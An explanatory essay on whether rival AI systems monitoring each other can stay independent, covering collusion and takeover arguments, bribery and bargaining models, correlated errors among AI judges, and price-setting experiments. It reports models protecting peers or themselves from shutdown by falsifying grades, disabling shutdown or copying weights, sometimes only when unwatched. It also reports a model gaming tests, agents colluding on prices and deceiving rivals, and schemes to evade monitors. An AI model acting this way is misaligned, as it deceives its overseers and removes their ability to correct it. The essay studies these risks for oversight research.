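All of these proposals need rivals of comparable strength, at least when one has to stop another. Brin explicitly calls for this, and LeCun's argument depends on similar computing power. Drexler's proposal needs it less, because a weak critic may still spot a fault in a strong system's plan, but the critic must be good enough to find faults that people would miss. In the factory example, the agents don't need equal intelligence, because each controls enough factories to prevent the harm. That works only while neither can seize the other's factories. Whether AI systems of similar strength will exist depends on how quickly the leading one pulls ahead.

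The rivals' goals and errors also have to be independent. Madison tried to keep the branches of government independent through separate appointments and salaries. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to have different developers, training data and owners, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to verify.

Misconduct must also leave evidence that someone can judge. Brin doesn't think people need to define bad behaviour in advance, but they do need to recognise it when a rival reports it. A forged invoice is easy to recognise. But if one AI system accuses another of slowly making voters more fearful, and the second says the first is lying to win the reward, people must decide which to believe, as a debate judge does.

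Finally, people need to control a reward that the systems want. Computing power is a plausible choice because more of it would help with most goals. But the reward has to compete with what a dishonest rival can offer. Suppose a system would earn 10 units of computing power by reporting a rival's plan to steal 100 units, and the rival offers it half in return for silence. If the theft has an even chance of succeeding, silence is worth 25 units on average, so the system does better by keeping quiet. If the system would also lose its registration, worth 40 units, when the theft fails, silence is worth only 5 units on average and reporting is the better choice.

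Both the reward and the penalty work only while people control the computers. The reward also makes the most successful informants stronger, which could eventually undermine the equality the scheme depends on. Brin therefore wants the largest systems to split.

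## Would rival AI systems collude instead?

Any scheme in which AI systems watch each other fails if they collude. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems would. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He argued that the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people.

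Yudkowsky argues that AI systems with different goals still gain by cooperating. A system that wants to make paper clips and one that wants to make staples disagree about how to use the world's steel, but each would rather have half of it than none. He also argues that people can't join the deal, because a deal is worth making only if each side can tell whether the other will keep it. He expects superintelligences to do this by reasoning about each other's code, which people couldn't do reliably.

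In Yudkowsky's example, the system that wants staples designs microscopic machines for people, and the system that wants paper clips checks the designs for hidden dangers. The designer offers half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through, and the checker accepts because it can verify that the offer is binding. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. Unlike people, the checker can see that this new system would divide everything between the two AIs.

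Yudkowsky made this point to Drexler later that year, in an online exchange about Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. He thought it hubris to expect 20 entities much smarter than their designers to settle for an outcome they all disliked, even if people had arranged matters so that betraying the others seemed to be each system's best choice. Drexler answered that nobody should dismiss a promising approach without something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a traitor, but doubted that developers could find such a set with present training methods.

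### Children governing a city of sociopaths

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people to a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths fight each other in factions, which benefits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

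Child kings have been in a similar position. Henry VI of England came to the throne in 1422 at nine months old. One of his uncles wanted to rule in his name, but the other lords refused to give the uncle full power, and Henry lived to govern for himself. Edward V became king in 1483 at age 12, and his uncle took the throne within three months. Rivalry among the strong can therefore protect a weak ruler for years, but it can also fail within months. The nobles needed a king because their own titles came from the crown, whereas a superintelligence might not need people for anything.

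Yudkowsky and Soares add that the stakes would be highest if people used untrustworthy systems to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence. Once people had one, the other systems would never get another chance to take over. In the comparison, the children ask the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children permanent rulers. The sociopaths would search hardest for a way to collude just before finishing the ritual.

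### What a report would cost

A simple model shows how much treasure the children might need. Suppose that N AI systems could seize something valuable, but only if all of them keep quiet. If nobody reports the plot, it succeeds with probability p and the systems share the prize equally. Each system believes that each of the others has a chance q of reporting. A system that reports gets a reward r, measured as a fraction of the prize, and a system that keeps quiet gets nothing if the plot fails. Silence pays if

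p × (1 − q)^(N − 1) / N > r

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the left side with two systems is 0.9 × 0.95 / 2, or about 0.43, so people would have to offer about 43% of the prize to get a report. With 20 systems, there is only a 38% chance that the other 19 all keep quiet, and each system would get only a twentieth of the prize, so the reward needed to get a report falls to about 1.7% of the prize.

| Systems in the plot | Chance that each other system reports | Price of a report, as a share of the prize |
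|---|---|---|
| 2 rivals | 5% | 43% |
| 20 rivals | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20 rivals | 0% | 4.5% |
| 20 copies with one shared goal | 0% | 90% |

The copies are hard to bribe because they don't have to divide anything among themselves. If all 20 want the same thing, each is satisfied when any of them gets it.

Whether a system reports also depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose that people offer 20 rivals a reward of 3%. If each is certain that the others will keep quiet, silence is worth 4.5%, so they all keep quiet. If each thinks there is a 1-in-40 chance that any given rival will report, silence is worth only 2.8%, so they all report. Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences could predict each other amounts to saying that they could reduce q to zero. That would raise the reward needed from 1.7% to 4.5%, but a large enough reward would still work.

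We can be less sure that people could deliver the reward. If a system thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, a 3% reward is worth 1.5% to it, which is no longer enough even when q is 5%. Business cartels show how much a reliable promise matters. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation had begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But the government was much stronger than the companies, and a superintelligence might see people as the weaker party.

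A bounty is also harder to offer credibly when the prize is larger. A bounty of 1.7% is modest when the plot is to steal a company's money, but 1.7% of the world's land is slightly larger than Algeria, and few systems plotting to take over the world would believe anyone who offered it.

The model also assumes that one report is enough to stop the plot. A reader of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Drexler objected that dictators keep their inner circles small, because plotters in a large group can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Who is right depends on whether a single refusal ruins the plot, which is one of Drexler's conditions.

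### Do rivals have anything to share?

Other readers of the exchange argued about whether AI systems with different goals would have any reason to cooperate. One thought that two systems with different long-term plans for the universe were in a constant-sum game, like chess, in which one player can gain only what the other loses. On this view, any alliance between the systems would last only until one could overpower the other.

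A second reader, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that the systems' payoffs would not always add up to the same total. The table gives the payoffs to systems A and B under each assumption.

| Outcome | If their goals are exact opposites | If each simply wants the universe for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | A: 1, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| B gets the universe | A: −1, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |
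| People switch both off | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Suppose two AI systems can cooperate to get rid of people and then toss a coin for the universe. If their goals are exact opposites, the coin toss is worth 0 to each on average, the same as being switched off, so neither has a reason to cooperate. If each simply wants the universe, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and being switched off is worth 0, so both should cooperate.

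The first reader replied that the case in the bottom row would almost never happen, because somebody always wins in the end. The reader saw people as a third player, and thought an AI system was as likely to join them against the other system as to join the other system against them. But two players can gang up on a third even when the total is constant, so this argument doesn't show that rivalry keeps people safe. Which two join forces depends on who can make the most reliable deals, and Yudkowsky argues that AI systems can make such deals with each other but not with people.

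Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thought building them would take far more control over an AI system's goals than developers have. The first reader thought it was easy, because a developer could change "make as many paper clips as possible" to "make as few as possible". That works for a goal someone has written down. Developers can also give two systems opposite scores in training, as in debate, where only one system wins, but a system trained to win debates may end up with a different goal.

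### Why rivals might bargain

Political scientists have studied a similar problem among states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war inflicts losses on both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the result that fighting would have produced.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10). Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest is better for both than fighting.

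Fearon thinks two problems explain why rational states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead. A state that says it is strong may be bluffing to get a better deal, so its rival can't take its word for it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders had a low opinion of Japan's army, and Japan kept its capabilities secret.

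The second is a commitment problem, in which a side can't make a believable promise because it would later gain by breaking it. Suppose state B is growing, and next year it would have an 80% chance of winning a war against state A. B can promise not to demand more territory then, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so A may attack now, while it still has the advantage.

Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. Fearon gives this explanation for war less weight, because states can usually compensate each other in some other way or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are also commitment problems. Two princes could toss a coin for the throne if each could trust the other to accept the result.

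AI systems that plotted against people would have a serious commitment problem. Once people were gone, the stronger system could turn on the weaker. If the weaker one foresaw this, it might prefer to keep people in power as protection. But a deal can be disastrous for a third party even if it doesn't last. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, which were bitter enemies, secretly agreed to divide Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later, but by then Poland had lost its independence.

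### Reading code and merging goals

Advanced AI systems might be able to solve these problems in ways that states can't. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others could check them easily. A system that had read another's code might know how strong the other was and whether it would keep its word.

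Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) illustrates how much this could change. Two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1. An agent that stops the other's theft gains 1, and the thief loses 2. If they meet only once, each always gains by stopping the other, so it seems that no cookie will be stolen. But suppose each agent can make a binding commitment to stop the other if, and only if, the other would stop it. Then both steal a cookie and neither interferes.

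Game theorists have shown how code could provide the commitment. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One program cooperates if the other is identical to it, and otherwise betrays it. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program. However, the copies must match exactly, so an extra space in one would make both programs betray each other.

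In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a sturdier version, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can each prove that the other will cooperate, even if their code is written differently, so they don't get stuck waiting for each other. The program also can't be tricked into cooperating with one that will defect, as long as its rules of proof are sound.

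The systems could instead merge their goals. The blog post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes them building a successor that gives some weight to each one's goals, then handing it all their resources. This would solve the commitment problem because no separate systems would be left to break the agreement.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how such a machine should act when the two parties have different beliefs as well as different goals. It has to shift weight towards the party whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose the parties start with equal weight, and something happens that the first thought 80% likely and the second 20% likely. From then on, the first party's goals count four times as much as the second's. Each side might accept this because it expects its own beliefs to be right, so a disagreement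 about the facts can make a merger easier.

The blog post also argues that superintelligences might collude without communicating. If there is a best way to reason, they would all come to reason in much the same way, so each could work out what the others would decide. The post compares them to two old friends who are questioned separately by the police about a crime and invent the same alibi, because each can guess what the other will say. A stranger arrested with them would tell a different story and take the blame.

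This is the most speculative part of the argument. Systems that reason in the same way may still have different information, and they could divide the gains in many ways. To collude without communicating, they would all have to choose the same plan, the same time to act and the same division.

Reading code may also be much harder in practice than in theory. Tennenholtz's and Barasz's programs are short and precise, whereas today's AI systems are networks of billions of numbers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano expects early advanced systems to be so messy that they could study each other only by watching behaviour and using the tools people have. A system would also need to know that the code it had read was the code its partner was running. But these are obstacles for early systems, and Yudkowsky's claim is about systems capable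 enough to overcome them.

### A deal in fiction

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems both have goals that their developers didn't intend. They design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments welcome as a way to enforce a peace treaty. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, and it later kills humanity.

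In the other ending, the American developers have regained control of their system but the Chinese have not. The Chinese system betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen. But it illustrates how two AI systems could make such a deal in full view of their governments if nobody in either government could check what they had agreed.

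### Who gets to negotiate

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that collusion doesn't require an exotic mechanism such as shared code. It asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers each nation help against the other. But the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and understand each other much better. They soon discover what the tribe is doing, use its offers to bargain with each other, and divide the land between them.

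Real cases have gone better than this, at least for a time. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made agreements with both the French and the English in North America, and for about half a century they used each empire's fear of the other to protect their position. They lost most of this advantage when Britain drove France out of Canada. They had been able to bargain because they had warriors and trade routes that both empires wanted. People could likewise bargain with AI systems only while they controlled things those systems needed.

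A comment below the post argues, more hopefully, that some AI systems would probably care about people at least a little, and that their overlapping goals would make them natural allies. The other systems would have only their opponents in common, so the ability to make reliable deals would help the friendlier systems most. This holds only if developers have partly succeeded in making several systems care about people, and if those systems are strong enough to win.

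### Drexler's and Christiano's replies

Drexler argues that people can arrange AI systems in at least one way that prevents collusion, so an example of collusion under a different arrangement doesn't refute him. He agrees that people should count several copies of a system as a single source of information, but he thinks that even copies can be kept from coordinating. Engineers can deny them a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions together. They can also save a system's state and run it again from that point with many variations, so that it can't tell which run is real. Drexler also prefers components with no lasting interests, which may have no ambitions for another system to appeal to.

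Christiano bases his reply on how developers train AI systems. In the most common method, they show a network a case, measure how well it did, and adjust its numbers slightly in whatever direction would have improved its score. The adjustment doesn't reward the network for influencing which cases come later. If stopping a thief would have earned a better score, the adjustment makes the network more likely to stop the next one, even if holding back would have brought it a favour in return. For problems with a simple mathematical shape, a theorem guarantees that the network's total score will be close to that of the best fixed setting of those numbers on the same cases.

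Large neural networks don't have that simple shape, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Christiano also warns that training might produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which could then decide to collude. He agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should rely on a group of such systems to do anything except pursue some mixture of their own goals. They disagree about whether developers have to build systems like that.

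In his 2022 reply, Christiano adds that oversight doesn't have to depend on what the systems want, because developers can keep searching until they find a critic that raises convincing objections to other systems' plans. Collusion would defeat this only if the systems wanted to cooperate and the search failed to produce critics that work. A critic could still work well throughout training and then raise no objection on the one occasion that mattered. Drexler's repeated runs would help only if that occasion looked like all the others.

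Yudkowsky had a different objection to systems that monitor each other. To catch a deceiver, a monitor has to be good at thinking about minds and deception, and that is the skill he least wants an untrustworthy system to have. He would rather build a single system that thinks about one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds. He also asked what people could do with systems too weak to collude before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that people could use them to design and build defences in advance, so that there would be little for stronger systems to take.

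### Two debaters or twenty reviewers

A middle view is that collusion depends mostly on the number and variety of the systems. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that the American constitution works partly because politicians' ability to collude is limited. It predicts that AI systems will have better tools for cooperation than politicians do, but leaves open how much better.

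One participant in the discussion of Drexler's proposal accepted that careful design could make collusion very unlikely among a large group of systems, but thought that in an unrestricted two-player game, such as debate, collusion would approach certainty as the players became more intelligent. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since a report requires 43% of the prize with two rivals and 1.7% with twenty. Two debaters that are copies of one model could be even harder to set against each other if they share a goal beyond winning the debate.

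He also suggested giving AI systems jobs in which collusion would achieve little. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through 200 towns. A conventional program can find it and prove that no shorter one exists, but may take far too long. AI systems could suggest which routes to rule out first, and the program would check each suggestion before using it. If the systems colluded to give bad advice, the company would wait longer for its answer, but the answer would still be right. This works only for problems whose answers a program can check.

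## How do today's AI systems behave when they judge or watch one another?

Companies already use language models to grade other models' answers, review their code and decide whether their work is good enough. An AI watcher can miss a mistake because it would have made the same one, or it can notice the mistake and cover it up. Accountants can fail in the same two ways. One who never learned how leases work can miss errors in them, and hiring a second accountant who took the same course won't help. One who is godfather to the treasurer's children may take the treasurer's side, and more accounting training won't prevent that.

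### Five watchers with one blind spot

Suppose five AI systems check a company's invoices for fraud, and each misses 20% of the false ones. If they make their mistakes independently, a false invoice gets past all five only about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5).

Now suppose that 5% of the false invoices contain a kind of forgery that none of the five systems can recognise, perhaps because they all learned from the same examples. Each system still misses 20% overall, but about 5% of the false invoices now get past all five, more than 150 times as many as before. Correlated error is this tendency of different systems to make the same mistake on the same case.

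| Number of watchers | All miss, if their errors are independent | All miss, if 5% of cases fool every watcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

A second watcher helps a lot in both columns. Beyond five, extra watchers with the same blind spot add almost nothing.

The 5% figure also holds only if the forgers don't know about the blind spot. A forger who discovered it would make only that kind of forgery, and all the watchers would miss every one.

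### How often language models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. Each model got about a third of the pairs wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

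A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote will be. In this case, the majority vote scored only 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model scored 84.2%.

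Some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that had divided the 100 people. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli also estimated that panels of people would provide about twice as many independent votes as the models.

AI models can share very specific mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If one dissenting model were enough to send a question to a person, people would see far more of the cases in which a correct answer was outvoted, along with many false alarms.

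Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in about 0.6%, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. By the formula above, the three models were worth only 1.4 independent judges. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison used 400 pairs of answers, and each model made only about 30 mistakes.

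### Where shared mistakes come from

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied why language models make similar mistakes, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors.

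They then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% had none. Part of this difference is harmless, because good rankings should agree about the weakest applicants. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would have struggled to find a firm whose model disagreed.

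*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models and tested some explanations. The models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and early evidence suggested that changing a model's basic design might not be enough to make its errors different.

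Hossain and colleagues tested whether training models to produce preferred answers caused the correlation. In three small models, one common form of this training slightly reduced it, from 0.17 to 0.15. The text that models learn from is an obvious remaining possible cause, because developers draw on much of the same internet, but none of these experiments isolated its effect.

This makes it harder to meet Drexler's condition that AI systems should have different histories. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Buying models from two companies may therefore give a customer little more independence than buying two from the same company.

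Adding weaker models to a panel of AI judges can help. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small, freely available models with six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes. On general questions, a majority vote of the mixed panel scored 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored highest of any group, at 71.3%.

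### Judges that favour similar models

Language models also tend to give their own work higher marks than it deserves, a bias known as self-preference. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models favoured their own summaries over others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more, and training a model to recognise its writing strengthened the bias.

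Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause in the same year. They found that a model gives higher marks to text it can easily predict, whether or not it wrote that text. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own.

Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

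A judge with no answer key can only compare an answer with its own. Suppose a judge would answer 80% of the questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A model that made exactly the same mistakes as the judge would score 100%, while a perfect model would score 80%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a serious problem for using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, because the weaker system would penalise correct answers that differ from its own.

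Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker teacher, and found that the strong model improved more when its mistakes were less like the teacher's.

### Models that protect other models

A model can show self-preference without having any goal for the system it is judging. The evidence that some models take another system's side comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Peer-preservation is when a model tries, without being told to, to keep another model from being shut down.

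Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Each model's job at a fictional company was to grade another model or look after the server that held it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the tested model to prevent this. It only had records of their past work together, which described the other model's behaviour as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.

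All eight models sometimes protected the other model. Some gave it an undeserved passing grade, and others disabled its shutdown or copied it to a different machine. Some protected it only when they didn't expect people to be watching. The models protected uncooperative models too, though less often than cooperative ones.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates of models protecting one another. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer model in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model in up to 97%. These figures come from the scenarios that produced each behaviour most often, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical model would do the same.

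Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal would be a nuisance for an employer, but much less dangerous than a false grade, because the employer would know the job hadn't been done. Song told Kahn that she didn't know why Claude behaved differently. Kahn points out that Anthropic promises in its written principles for Claude to try to preserve old models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is serious.

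Yang found in a separate experiment with four models (*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*) that the presence of another model also made some of them more likely to protect themselves. The table combines two of Yang's results with the figures Kahn reports for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Protected itself when alone | Protected itself when another model was present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 31% |
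| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% |

Some of Yang's four models overrode shutdown decisions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. So a model can do this job as instructed, even though all eight models in the larger study sometimes failed to.

Potter and colleagues don't know what causes peer-preservation. They suggest that models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, applying an overly broad idea of harm, or acting on a real preference for keeping models running. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models rarely protected themselves once instructions no longer stressed the importance of finishing the task. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language, so pressure to finish the task doesn't seem to explain the behavior here.

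AI agents have also acted together against a real target. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

### The same test with a human colleague

Another team repeated the peer-preservation experiments later in 2026 with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and colleague 50 times. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to colleagues with a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results from those they had published when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Google may have altered the model in the meantime, so the most striking rates may come from a version that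 nobody can test any more.

The replication also tested four models on an otherwise identical story in which the AI colleague was replaced by a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. The models protected the person about as often as they had protected the AI.

This is strong evidence against reading the original results as solidarity among machines. A model that sided with AI systems against people should have done less for the human employee. The results fit better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or with a habit of rewarding helpfulness. The experiment can't rule out a small preference for AI, because 50 runs per combination would probably miss one. It also didn't make the models choose between a person and an AI system.

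A watcher that falsifies grades out of kindness is still as unreliable for its employer as one that does it out of loyalty to other machines, but the remedies may differ. If the cause is an overly broad idea of harm, developers might be able to correct it with better training or clear instructions about when a shutdown is acceptable. Loyalty to other machines would be a conflict over goals, which is what pessimists about rival AI systems fear.

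Misunderstanding the job doesn't seem to fully explain why the models protected other AI systems. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. Another language model sorted these records, so the figure may not be exact.

Within the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models generally protected other models less, although the decline was uneven. The team also tested a small model, OLMo 3, at three stages of its training. Its total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16%, 18% and 15%), but by the end it copied the other model less often and more often behaved well only when it expected monitoring. A developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training was solving the problem.

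### When AI agents set prices

The models in these experiments gained nothing by protecting another model, but sellers in a market can all gain by keeping prices high, as long as none undercuts the others. Simulated markets can therefore show whether AI agents learn to cooperate at buyers' expense.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple programs repeatedly set the prices of competing products, learning by trial and error which prices were most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to collude. Their profits typically reached about 85% on a scale where 0% is the profit in a competitive market and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels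 hold together.

The effect weakened with more competitors but did not disappear. The programs reached 64% on the same scale with three sellers and 56% with four. They also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take far too long in most real markets.

Language models need much less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other, and prices settled well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Reminding the models that a lower price would usually sell more units lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

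Market rules also affect how AI systems compete. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) simulated auctions in which learning programs bid against each other. The programs learned to keep their bids low when the winner paid its own bid, but not when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive. But publishing each supplier's prices made the Danish concrete market less competitive. Transparency can therefore help or hurt competition, depending on what competitors learn from it.

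Penalties can also reduce collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation by Cristian Chica and colleagues in which learning programs set prices for competing online platforms. Without intervention, the programs reliably learned to keep prices high. When the researchers penalised any platform whose price rose above the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But they built the penalty into the way the programs learned, whereas a regulator would have to detect high prices from outside and make the owners pay.

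Open agreements between AI agents can be less stable than they look. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to agree on prices. It was still trying to beat them in other ways, and sent them to expensive suppliers when they asked where to buy stock. Someone investigating the price agreement might therefore have found a rival with a reason to complain.

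### AI systems that catch each other

AI systems also find faults in each other's work, sometimes better than people do. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the AI's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

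The critic was closely related to the system it criticised, so a watcher can still be useful when it comes from the same family of models. McAleese and colleagues had trained the critic specifically to find faults, which probably helped it notice mistakes that it might have made itself. Its main weakness was that it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

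A weaker model can sometimes catch a stronger one. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model more capable than GPT-4o had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by making its code pass the tests without solving the problem. As a monitor, GPT-4o caught 60% of the main kinds of cheating when it saw only what the model did, and 95% when it could also read the model's written reasoning. GPT-4o didn't have to be as good at programming as the model it watched, because the model often openly stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. But the reasoning became a much less reliable guide when training also rewarded the model for reasoning that looked honest.

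Several copies of an AI investigator can find more than a single copy. In 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built such an investigator and had it examine the model with a concealed goal that human teams had audited earlier. A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time. When another AI system combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The copies had the same knowledge and presumably the same blind spots, but each searched in a different place. Extra copies therefore help mainly when any of them would recognise the problem if it came across it.

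An AI system that reports misconduct can also report things that never happened. In a 2025 test, also by Andon Labs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was running a simulated vending business when it wrongly decided that the business had closed. It noticed that it was still paying the $2 daily fee and tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. A court for accusations between AI systems, as Brin proposes, would need a way to dismiss complaints like this with little effort.

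Idowu and colleagues suggest deliberately creating whistleblowers by offering AI agents the immunity that governments give to the first company to report a cartel. Such immunity saved the truck maker MAN a European fine of about €1.2 billion. Platforms could also add agents whose only job is to look for collusion. These proposals don't show that such agents would work. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer can change a punished agent slightly and release it again, the problem that Brin's registered identities are meant to solve.

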